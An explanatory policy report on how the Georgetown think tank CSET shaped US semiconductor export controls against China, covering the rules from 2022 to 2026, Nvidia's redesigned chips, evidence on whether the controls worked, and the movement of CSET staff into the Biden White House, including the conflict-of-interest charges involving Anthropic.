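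China could also retaliate. It supplied 80% of American rare earth imports and half of the gallium the United States needed. Khan thought supplies would adjust, since China's share of rare earth mining had fallen from 97% to 71% after the country briefly restricted exports in 2010. He called the gallium risk "only moderate" because most chips don't use the metal and other countries could produce more. China restricted gallium exports in 2023.

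Other analysts doubted that separating the supply chains was worthwhile. MERICS's *Mapping China's place in the global semiconductor industry* (2021) questioned whether such "decoupling" served the national interest and warned of the "daunting expense" of weaponizing the supply chain and moving it home. The paper appeared during a worldwide chip shortage, when new Chinese factories offered some hope of relief.

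### Equipment first, chips only for some buyers

In January 2021 Khan proposed to keep these costs down by restricting equipment much more tightly than finished chips. The United States and its allies would normally refuse to sell Chinese fabs the tools and materials for making advanced chips, but they would continue to sell the chips themselves to China, except to certain buyers.

Equipment is easier to control. The machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the manufacturer's staff to install them. Khan knew of no case in which a Chinese buyer had diverted one to another fab. Lithography tools are also specific to particular nodes, so governments can choose the oldest node the controls cover, and Khan compared four possible cutoffs.

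| Cutoff for equipment | Cost of using chips just older than the cutoff, compared with 5 nm | Chinese equipment market affected (2021 projection) | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective, since China already had many such fabs |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective, at least at first |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
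| 5 nm and below | Less than 2 times | $0 | Possibly too weak to matter |

Moving the cutoff from 16 nm to 28 nm would raise China's cost disadvantage 2.6-fold and the sales at stake nearly sevenfold. Khan thought either cutoff would be more sustainable than 45 nm. Existing fabs in China owned by American or allied companies could be exempt, but new ones could not.

Khan wanted finished chips "broadly permitted for peaceful, commercial uses" but denied to the Chinese state, supercomputing centers, human rights violators and anyone working with the military. Chinese companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than Beijing's $15 billion in subsidies, and those purchases helped keep the foreign industry ahead. They also kept China dependent, which gave the sellers leverage. Khan and Carrick Flynn (2020) had already argued that China's reliance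 on democracies for advanced chips was in those countries' strategic interest.

A ban on selected buyers is hard to enforce because chips are small and a civilian company can pass them on or use them for military work. Khan saw a similar problem in cloud computing, where a Chinese organization could set up an American shell company and rent chips without importing any. He recommended that cloud providers check the identity and plans of customers who made very large purchases. He also proposed that sellers of leading AI chips report who bought them and how many. Governments could then restrict sales to anyone who developed AI for military use or in unsafe or unethical ways.

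Khan's stated aims were not always consistent. He wrote that governments should not use controls for purely economic ends, but one of his two main goals was to keep chip production in the United States and allied countries. He also suggested that Washington offer to relax the strictest controls if China ended its subsidies. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from this that the policy was partly about market share.

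CSET's authors also differed over how far export controls should go. Khan's 2020 brief called for limits on China's access to chipmaking technology but set no rule for sales of finished chips, while his 2021 paper argued for protecting most civilian sales. In 2026, McFaul and Bresnick went further and argued for slowing China's commercial AI companies. If they are right that civilian progress in AI soon becomes military progress, distinguishing peaceful buyers from dangerous ones offers much less protection than Khan hoped.

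### Controls that CSET advised against

Khan and Mann wrote that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms were not effective targets for export controls. They are easy to copy, and researchers publish many of them openly. America has 96% of the market for chip design software, but users can pirate programs that run on their own computers. Khan therefore treated limits on selling this software to Chinese chip designers as a backup if controls on equipment and materials failed. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* likewise notes that software and intellectual property are easier to transfer than machines.

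Khan warned that a broad ban on chip sales to China could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry. He opposed unilateral US controls on goods that other countries could also supply. Even reviewing each sale and approving most of them could drive buyers who feared a delay or refusal to foreign suppliers.

Khan was also concerned about the rules on "deemed exports", which require an American employer to get a license before showing controlled technology to certain foreign staff. In 2019 licenses for Chinese nationals took nearly seven weeks on average, and some took eight months. He estimated that at most about 6,000 Chinese nationals held highly skilled technical jobs in the American chip industry and related fields, compared with a total chip workforce of about 241,000. He recommended exempting experienced staff from any new rules of this kind. If companies had to dismiss them,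 many would return to China with the expertise that the other controls were meant to keep out.

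## From CSET's proposals to the chip rules, and what the rules have done

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. CSET had published Khan's proposals 21 months earlier, and he had since joined the White House staff. BIS adopted much of what he had recommended on machines, but it took a step on finished chips that he had advised against.

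The right-hand column below comes mainly from the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

| Subject | Khan's proposals, January 2021 | Rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Refuse advanced tools to Chinese fabs, preferably from 28 or 16 nm down | Normally refuse tools for fabs making logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or advanced memory |
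| Materials | Restrict photoresists and photomasks together with Japan and others | Restrict anything under US jurisdiction that is bound for those fabs |
| Foreign-owned fabs in China | Possibly exempt existing ones | Judge each application separately |
| Allies | Act together | Act alone |
| Finished chips | Sell for peaceful commercial use, refuse dangerous buyers | Normally refuse all buyers in China above a performance limit |
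| Chips made abroad with American tools | Use this power sparingly | Apply it to all of China |
| Foreign staff of American companies | Exempt experienced staff from new rules | Exempt them from the new license requirement for advanced chips |
| Cloud computing | Check large customers | Nothing |
| Reports on who buys AI chips | Require them | Nothing |

### Where the rule went further

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, gave a strategic reason for selling chips to China. If Chinese companies could not import them, they would buy from Chinese fabs and help those fabs grow. BIS instead required a license to send any chip above its limit to anyone in China, whether a weapons laboratory or an online retailer that wanted the chips to recommend products.

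When BIS explained its new limits on Americans who help Chinese fabs, it wrote that military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which goods were for military use. If so, licensing officers can't reliably separate peaceful buyers from dangerous ones, which counts against Khan's approach. Three months after the rule, CNAS (2023) nevertheless published an argument close to Khan and Flynn's, that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American technology and cut off supplies when necessary.

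One part of the rule targeted particular buyers, as Khan had wanted. It gave BIS power over more foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organizations already on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. These organizations included seven national supercomputing centers and companies such as iFlytek.

The lack of allied controls mattered little for AI chips, because American companies designed most of the best ones, but it mattered more for chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands did not agree to restrict its most advanced immersion scanners until March 2023, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Schneider described a chart showing that equipment exports doubled after the controls began. Buchanan, who went from CSET's founding team to the White House, replied that the government could have claimed authority over foreign-made tools and banned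 them instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese. Khan's paper had recommended negotiating first.

### The limits and the chips designed to fit under them

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance. This is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 can do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992. The 2022 rule covered chips, including the A100, that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

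Nvidia then made a version called the A800, with the same computing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second, and sold it legally in China. It made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that she would control any chip redesigned around a limit "the very next day", but in practice BIS took a year.

The October 2023 revision dropped the link speed test. A data center chip needed a full license for China if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density of at least 5.92. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. BIS wanted a lower limit because a buyer can replace one chip that scores 5,100 with three that score 1,700. But a limit of 1,600 alone would have caught old chips and gaming chips, as Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise explained in a CSET analysis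 of more than 100 products. The density test spared most of these. The revision also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9. A lighter, faster licensing process applied to chips that scored at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2, so the H20 narrowly missed both thresholds. It also had a lot of fast memory, which neither measure counted. Fast memory matters because a processor sits idle when data reach it too slowly, especially when a model is answering users.

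In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. This hurt Chinese companies that bought the memory to attach to their own processors, but Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its memory already installed. BIS also claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment and blacklisted 140 more companies. One of its new warnings to suppliers was about fabs that shared a building or were physically connected. SMIC had used a bridge for carrying wafers to connect an advanced fab, which suppliers could not serve, to an older one that they could.

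Buchanan told ChinaTalk that, in hindsight, he would have used the density test in 2022 and restricted memory sooner. CSET's researchers had also underestimated the importance of memory in 2021.

### Ordinary processors caught by the rules

By 2024 the limits also covered chips that BIS probably never meant to control. That August, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Brian Love published CSET's *A Growing Yard*, whose title plays on the Biden administration's promise of a "small yard" of controlled technologies behind a "high fence". They had analyzed more than 900 AI chip products. Among the CPUs, they found four that might need a full license for China and 13 Intel Xeon processors that might need the faster kind.

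The 13 Intel processors are better evidence than the other four, one of which, Tesla's D1, was designed to train AI and is hardly an ordinary processor. The Intel chips had crossed the threshold because designers were adding circuits that multiply grids of numbers, the main calculation in AI. Some cloud providers, including Alibaba's cloud business, were already offering CPUs with these circuits as a substitute for AI chips when running trained models.

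CPU makers seldom publish the figure that BIS uses, so exporters have to calculate it, and BIS had not said which clock speed to use. For example, suppose a CPU has 64 cores, each doing 2,048 operations on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle. At a base speed of 1.9 billion cycles per second it scores about 1,990, and at a boosted speed of 2.9 billion it scores about 3,040. If its density is around 2, exporting it requires a license when the score is calculated at the boosted speed, but not at the base speed.

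Feldgoise and his co-authors did not tell BIS whether to exempt CPUs. An exemption would give China more chips for running AI models and free its scarcer AI chips for training. Without one, American companies would probably disable the new circuits in the CPUs they sold to China, and worried Chinese customers would switch to domestic CPUs. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China. The co-authors recommended that, if BIS kept the controls, it provide clearer instructions for calculating scores and better warning signs for foundries. Feldgoise and Dohmen disclosed that they also advised the law firm Covington & Burling on semiconductor policy, but anyone can check the calculations against the public data sheets they are based on.

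### How much of this was CSET's doing

The best evidence of CSET's influence is Buchanan's account to ChinaTalk that a small group, including Khan and himself, arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power was central to AI. Many of them had written about it in 2019 and 2020, he said, and "the theory was worked out long before". Khan did that work at CSET. Some details of the rule also resemble his paper, such as the separate treatment of foreign-owned fabs and the use of American design software as a legal basis for controlling chips made abroad. CSET had also sent BIS its data on chokepoints in a formal comment.

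But the government was already moving in this direction. In February 2015, four years before CSET opened, BIS blacklisted Chinese supercomputing centers that it believed were helping develop nuclear weapons. It added five more supercomputing organizations in June 2019. Khan cited the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei as legal precedent. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also recommended working with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict lithography tools. Matheny sat on that commission, so its advice was not entirely independent of CSET.

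Chivvis and Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials for *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (2026) and concluded that the administration built on earlier efforts and made them more systematic. These officials, like Buchanan, had reason to present their own decisions as farsighted.

CSET's publications are a poor explanation for the broadest part of the policy, the ban on selling advanced chips to any Chinese buyer, because Khan had argued against it. Buchanan said his own conviction came partly from 2020 research showing that AI models improve predictably with more computing power, and from the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 that year. He described his view as "always maximalist". In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, announced that the United States would seek "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Its earlier aim had been to stay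 only a couple of generations ahead.

Tighter limits on equipment would therefore probably have come without CSET, though perhaps later and with cruder technical rules. The center contributed a detailed map of the industry and some of the people who knew how to use it. Once in office, those people went beyond what CSET had published.

### The sales Trump allowed, and the rules in late 2026

The second Trump administration tightened the chip rules and then loosened them. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20, and that summer it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip again. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200 in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much as the H20 and more than three times the 2022 limit.

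The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. BIS now considers an application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Sellers must show that American customers will not have to wait, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers and keep out military users. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of those to American users, so if Nvidia delivers a million H200s in the United States, it can send at most 500,000 to China.

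These conditions are in some ways closer to Khan's plan than Biden's ban was, since they permit commercial sales, exclude the military and collect information about users. But Khan had also warned, when discussing equipment, that officials who judge each sale separately usually approve it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Kessler publicly argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to a bureau statement.

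CSET's analysts have been critical. Three months after the new rule, McFaul and Bresnick made their case for limiting sales to China's commercial AI companies. In August 2026, Bresnick wrote an article in Barron's on the tension between promoting chip exports and protecting national security. CSET lists the article as "How America's Dizzying AI Strategy Plays Into China's Hands".

The administration tightened the rules again in November 2026. Until then, Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other companies' data centers abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). Khan had warned of this cloud computing gap, and Dohmen and Feldgoise had pointed out in 2023 that it was still open. BIS acted after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that was the focus of an investigation into the diversion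 of Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before the announcement. The scandal seems to have influenced the timing more than CSET's warnings did.

| Export | Treatment in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips up to about the level of the H200, to users in China | Decided case by case, with the January conditions |
| Stronger chips, to users in China | Normally refused |
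| Advanced chips for Chinese companies' own data centers abroad | Normally refused |
| Advanced chips for other companies' data centers abroad that serve Chinese customers | License required |
| Advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil | License required |

The list of five countries comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). News reports differ on when the November rule began. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said it would take effect in 90 days. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), published four days later, reported that BIS gave the date as November 19. The January rule left the earlier controls on chipmaking equipment in place.

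In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China's government was also limiting imports, and it approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August. On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped selling the chips to China (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*). BIS still permits the sales.

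### The case that the controls worked

China still can't make enough advanced chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. His agency had an interest in showing that its controls worked, but that can't explain such a large difference. SMIC did produce a 7 nm chip for a Huawei phone in 2023, but it used older lithography machines that need several exposures to make a fine pattern, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. Khan and Flynn had predicted that China would not get past 7 nm for the foreseeable future without EUV machines, and their prediction has been roughly right.

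The shortage also affects China's AI laboratories. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2022 limit. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence that the 2022 limit was badly drawn than that chip limits are useless.

The shortage becomes more serious as demand for computing power grows. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are really about AI and should therefore be judged by the gap in computing power. It estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs and cites forecasts that leading systems could need millions by 2030. A country that can smuggle or stockpile enough chips to train a model like GPT-4 may be unable to get enough for its successors. Buchanan defended the controls more modestly,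 saying that they give the United States time, which helps only if the country uses it.

### The case that they failed

The controls were supposed to stop China from building more advanced fabs. Khan's paper predicted that with a cutoff at 16 nm, close to the one BIS chose, China would struggle to keep the little capacity it had and would fail to add any. Instead, SMIC moved to 7 nm and began making Huawei's AI chips. Khan had also expected Chinese toolmakers to lose customers. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch et al., 2024) argued that the controls had the opposite effect, greatly speeding up China's efforts to replace American equipment with its own tools and those of other countries.

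China wanted to be self-sufficient in chips long before 2022, and Khan and Flynn cited a plan to spend $150 billion on the industry over ten years. So the controls can't be responsible for all of its progress. But they gave Chinese companies a reason to accept inferior domestic products, which subsidies alone had not done. The controls were also weaker than CSET's plan, because the allies joined late and fabs had time to stock up.

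America's leverage appears to have shrunk as well. Supporters of chip sales argue that Nvidia's software ties engineers to its products and keeps money flowing to American companies, and CNAS (2025) saw some merit in this argument. But James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that when Washington offered the H200, Beijing held back imports while Chinese-made chips took over the home market. This suggests that Khan and Flynn were right to worry about pushing Chinese buyers toward domestic suppliers, and that selling more chips now won't easily restore China's old dependence on American chips.

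Enforcement has been poor. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. Their middle estimate was 140,000, not far below Huawei's maximum output for 2025. CSIS noted reports of single orders worth more than $100 million, some for whole servers. Renting chips was even easier than smuggling them, because the chips didn't have to cross a border.

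Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones, and many are free to download. Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, may be one reason they have kept up. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation lets a laboratory benefit from computing power it never had to buy, and chip controls don't prevent it. Supporters of the controls can reply that a company that has to copy is still behind.

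The costs of the rules have grown as the rules have expanded. In *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, Triolo argues that a policy meant for a few critical technologies now covers large parts of the chip and computing industries. The CPUs in CSET's study are an example of how the rules can expand without anyone deciding to expand them.

BIS justified the rules mainly by their effect on China's military, but that is the effect with the least evidence. Procurement notices CSET collected show that PLA units requested Nvidia chips after the controls began, and DeepSeek's models are available to any unit that wants them. Neither fact shows how well equipped the PLA would be without the controls. Dohmen and Feldgoise wrote in 2023 that it was an "open question" whether restricting chips would slow China's weapons programs, and no public evidence has settled it since.

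## Moving staff into government

Several of the officials behind the chip rules had worked at CSET, which had always meant to supply the government with people as well as reports. Open Philanthropy listed preparing staff, students, faculty and affiliates for "key roles within the policy community" among the goals of its 2019 grant. CSET stated a more ambitious aim in an early mission statement, reproduced by the influence-tracking website LittleSis, to "prepare a generation of policymakers, analysts, and diplomats".

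CSET began by hiring former officials, who knew how to get back into government. Its younger analysts learned to write for officials by doing it. Some staff took temporary fellowships in congressional offices or agencies, and university employees could also go on leave and keep their jobs. By 2021, according to CSET, current staff held fellowships in the legislative and executive branches. Former staff worked for Congress, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president. CSET gave no names or totals, so outsiders can't tell how many junior analysts made the move, though the careers of its senior people are much easier to trace.

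### Matheny on the AI commission

Matheny was advising the government before CSET opened. In 2018 Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, nominated him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to LittleSis. Matheny kept the seat while he ran CSET. The commission's other members included technology executives such as Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

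The commission worked on many of the same subjects as the center. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) covered the AI workforce and AI hardware, among other topics, and included draft legislation for Congress. The commission's final report of March 2021 called for joint limits on chipmaking tools with Japan and the Netherlands. It also proposed making official policy of an old licensing practice, keeping China's chip industry two generations behind, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. The White House dropped that standard 18 months later.

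CSET has cited the commission's use of its research as a sign of influence, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because CSET's director was one of the commissioners.

### Four careers

Four people from CSET took prominent posts in the Biden White House in 2021.

| Person | Before CSET | At CSET | In government from 2021 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA | Founding director | Three White House technology posts, March 2021 to June 2022 | President of RAND from July 2022 |
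| Tarun Chhabra | Posts at the NSC, the Pentagon and the Brookings Institution | Senior fellow | NSC, 2021 to 2025 | Head of national security policy at Anthropic |
| Ben Buchanan | University teacher and author | Director of the CyberAI project | NSC, then special adviser on AI from June 2023 to January 2025 | Assistant professor at Johns Hopkins |
| Saif Khan | Lawyer at technology companies | Research fellow on chips | NSC, then a House committee and the Commerce Department | Fellow at the Institute for Progress |

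Matheny was deputy assistant to the president, coordinator for technology at the NSC and a deputy director of the science office, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. The think tank RAND (2022) announced him as its next president in June 2022, four months before the chip rule, and he still led it in April 2026. Chhabra later held the NSC coordinator's title. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* credits him with leading policy development on export controls, investment and data security.

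Matheny and Chhabra both worked at CSET between government jobs. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026), Chhabra had already been a director of strategic planning at the NSC and a speechwriter for the secretary of defense. CSET can hardly be credited with training either man for government, but it gave them time to study AI.

Buchanan and Khan better fit what the founders had in mind. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he had never worked in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Khan had degrees in physics and law and had worked on intellectual property at companies including Hewlett-Packard. At CSET he wrote the papers on chip controls and testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and by 2021 he was working on the same subject in the White House. According to ARLIS, he also held a visiting post at Maryland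 for part of his time at the NSC. IFP's *Saif Khan* lists his later jobs as senior adviser to the House committee on China and counselor to the secretary of commerce, for whom he coordinated AI policy.

Their work went beyond export controls. Buchanan said Chhabra and Khan deserved "tremendous credit" for their work on the 2022 CHIPS Act, which subsidizes US chip factories, and claimed none for himself. As special adviser, Buchanan coordinated the administration's work on AI, including a hiring drive that he thought brought in more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024. Former CSET staff would have been a tiny part of a workforce that size, but a few held posts where they could shape decisions for everyone else.

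All four took jobs outside CSET when they left government. A think tank that places its staff in government therefore has to keep replacing them, often just when their expertise is most in demand.

### How Buchanan joined the White House

Buchanan kept his job at Georgetown when he went to work at the White House. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows this by letting universities and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies. Congress originally wanted the law to strengthen state and local governments, partly by sending them federal experts. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) reports that within about five years, federal agencies were using it to borrow experts for themselves. By 2022, borrowed staff filled nearly one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation.

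The steps below come mainly from *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide by OPM, the government's personnel office. The details of Buchanan's case come from the Washington Examiner.

1. An agency chooses someone who has held a regular job at an eligible organization for at least 90 days. Matheny, by then in the White House, chose Buchanan, who had worked for him at CSET.
2. The agency, the employer and the employee sign an agreement. It covers the duties, the length of the assignment, the benefits to each organization and the division of costs. OPM doesn't have to approve it or receive a copy.
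3. The employee usually joins on "detail", which means staying on the home employer's payroll. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits.
4. The agency repays all, some or none of the cost. The federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan at the end of each month.
5. The employee works in government for up to two years, and the agency can extend this by two more. Federal ethics laws apply throughout.
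6. The employee can return to the old job or a comparable one. Buchanan left the White House in January 2025 and went to Johns Hopkins instead.

Repayment matters more than which institution pays the salary, because it determines who ultimately funds the work. Suppose an expert costs a university $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. If the agency repays all of it, taxpayers bear the cost. If the agency repays nothing, the university or its donors have given the government $180,000 worth of staff time. The Examiner did not report how much Georgetown received or how long Buchanan's arrangement lasted, but the monthly reimbursement put his case much closer to full repayment.

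The law helps agencies that can't hire specialists quickly or match their outside pay. But it also lets officials avoid open competition, and critics complained of "buddy-buddy" hiring as early as the 1970s. Matheny's choice of a former colleague fits that description, though he had unusually good information about Buchanan's work.

An employee on loan to the government also has two employers. Cui and colleagues thought this mattered less for tenured professors, whose university jobs are safe whatever they do in government. Their argument applies less to Buchanan, whom Open Philanthropy's grant page described in 2019 as an assistant teaching professor, a rank that normally doesn't carry tenure.

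### The charge about Anthropic

The Examiner published these details on April 17, 2026, after obtaining documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It also reported a conflict-of-interest charge, that a donor with a stake in the AI company Anthropic had financed the think tank whose staff then wrote rules the company liked. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Buchanan entered the White House at about the same time and helped restrict chip exports to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls.

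The article said the Trump administration had rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", without naming it. The rule was probably one from January 2025 that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The 2022 controls on China remained, although Trump loosened them.

Anthropic could plausibly gain from the China controls, since they deny computing power to Chinese competitors. But the legal definition of a conflict is narrower than the one used in the charge. Federal law bars officials from working on particular matters in which they, their close family or their outside employer have a financial interest. Buchanan's outside employer was Georgetown, and the law doesn't extend to the investments of an employer's donors. It also gives university staff on full-time leave extra freedom to work on general rules.

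Clear violations usually involve a much more direct link between an official's government work and the interests of their outside employer. In the 1990s, a manager on loan to the Pentagon from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory directed $40.8 million in purchases, about $11 million of which went to the laboratory. Cui and colleagues also describe an official on loan to the housing department who ran its policy division from 2011 to 2014 while serving as deputy director of an industry group. Her division developed rules for the organizations her group represented, which the department's inspector general called an "inherent conflict of interest".

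The dates also weaken the charge against Buchanan. He argued in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2020, before Anthropic existed, that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. However, he told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical evidence for his view was a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who went on to found the company. So Anthropic's founders did influence the policy, but through published research that anyone could check.

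Buchanan replied to the Examiner that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and had taken direction only from Biden and senior White House officials. He said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and pointed out that Trump had also used the 1970 law to hire AI experts. In the reply as printed, he did not mention Moskovitz's investment. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

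Chhabra has a more direct connection to Anthropic, because he now works there. Officials who hope for a job in an industry may favor policies it wants, but the chip controls had been in force for more than two years when he left the White House. An AI company that supports export controls also has an obvious reason to hire someone who already believes in them. People also move from government and companies to CSET. CSET lists on its advisory board Joel Meyer, a former Homeland Security official who heads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies.

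### Cruz's letters

In January 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, began a review of the use of outside staff after Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the administration. In July 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, questioned the practice in letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation, and the Commerce and Transportation departments.

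In the Transportation letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz noted that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set agencies more than 100 tasks. He said that by April 2024 they had finished all those due within 180 days, although they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. He suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work. Citing a New York Post report, he wrote that Moskovitz was paying people in AI roles at the NSC, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. He concluded that large technology companies were influencing policy "from the inside", and asked for the names, duties and agreements of everyone on loan.

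Cruz did not mention CSET or Buchanan, and his argument fits Buchanan's case poorly. He complained that agencies were getting talent "at no cost", but the government reimbursed Georgetown. He also treated a philanthropist's grants as a company's actions. Moskovitz had co-founded Facebook, but Open Philanthropy was not part of it. Technology companies also disagreed about AI policy, and the chip controls reduced Nvidia's sales.

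His complaint about secrecy was stronger. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to OPM, and the public didn't know how Georgetown was repaid until a records request revealed it, about five years after Buchanan started. Cui and colleagues, who broadly defend the law, recommended that agencies publish more about senior officials on loan and that department heads personally approve some of the appointments.

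In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also released, Cruz asked about RAND's part in drafting the executive order and accused RAND of helping the administration censor social media. Matheny had acknowledged that RAND assisted the White House, although a spokesperson described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also called Matheny a current member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but according to Anthropic, Matheny had stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

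The Trump administration has since faced similar questions. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* that Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, would not rule out conflicts of interest among people who came from private companies.

### Does a shared employer mean a shared policy?

Employers choose people partly for their views, so former colleagues will often agree whether or not anyone is directing them. To show that CSET steered the administration, a critic would need more specific evidence. The best would be messages or drafts from the center or its donors that officials then followed. A policy that only CSET had proposed would also help, as would an official who changed their views after joining the center and then acted on the new ones.

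The Examiner reported no such instructions and acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean the center or its donors had dictated anyone's opinions. It added that donors often support people who already agree with them, which still gives wealthy people's preferences more weight in policy debates.

Much of the evidence suggests the White House hired people for views they already held. Buchanan named five members of the small group behind the chip controls. He, Chhabra and Khan had worked at CSET, while Teddy Collins had spent five years at Google DeepMind. The fifth was Chris McGuire. The group still had to persuade Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and then other agencies, which took until October 2022. Buchanan recalled someone telling him in a meeting that he had worked out the theory but that "what we're doing here is practice".

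The former CSET staff also departed from Khan's published advice to keep China dependent on American chips. Chhabra rejected that strategy in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, saying that China usually buys a technology until it can make its own, then shuts out the American supplier. He challenged listeners to name a sector where keeping China "addicted" had worked. Chhabra was speaking in September 2025, as an Anthropic employee, so the interview doesn't show what he thought in 2022, but the rule he helped produce did depart from Khan's approach to finished chips.

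CSET may still have influenced what these people believed before they entered government. Buchanan said he formed his conviction about computing power between 2018 and 2020, and he joined the center in 2019. Khan developed his case for equipment controls there. The center gave both men time to work out their ideas and colleagues to test them on. It also introduced them to Matheny, who was soon in a position to hire.

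Even when an administration chooses freely among the available experts, a donor can affect the choice by paying for some people and not others to become experts. Open Philanthropy had set out to do this when it publicly listed policy careers among the center's goals. Matheny and Chhabra would probably have found senior posts without CSET, given their earlier careers. It is harder to imagine Khan, a former company lawyer, running chip policy at the NSC in 2021 without his two years of research at the center.

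Georgetown's agreement for Buchanan could help answer the question, because every agreement under the 1970 law is supposed to state the goals of the assignment and what each organization will gain from it. The agreement would support the critics if it mentioned promoting CSET's research, and Buchanan's account if it described only the government's need for an expert and the experience he would bring back to the classroom.

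### The Horizon Institute

Remco Zwetsloot, who led CSET's early research on AI talent, later made placing people in policy jobs his main work. He co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which funds fellows with technical knowledge to work in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. CSET's staff sometimes moved into government after producing research, but Horizon's fellows can go directly into policy jobs without having written any reports.

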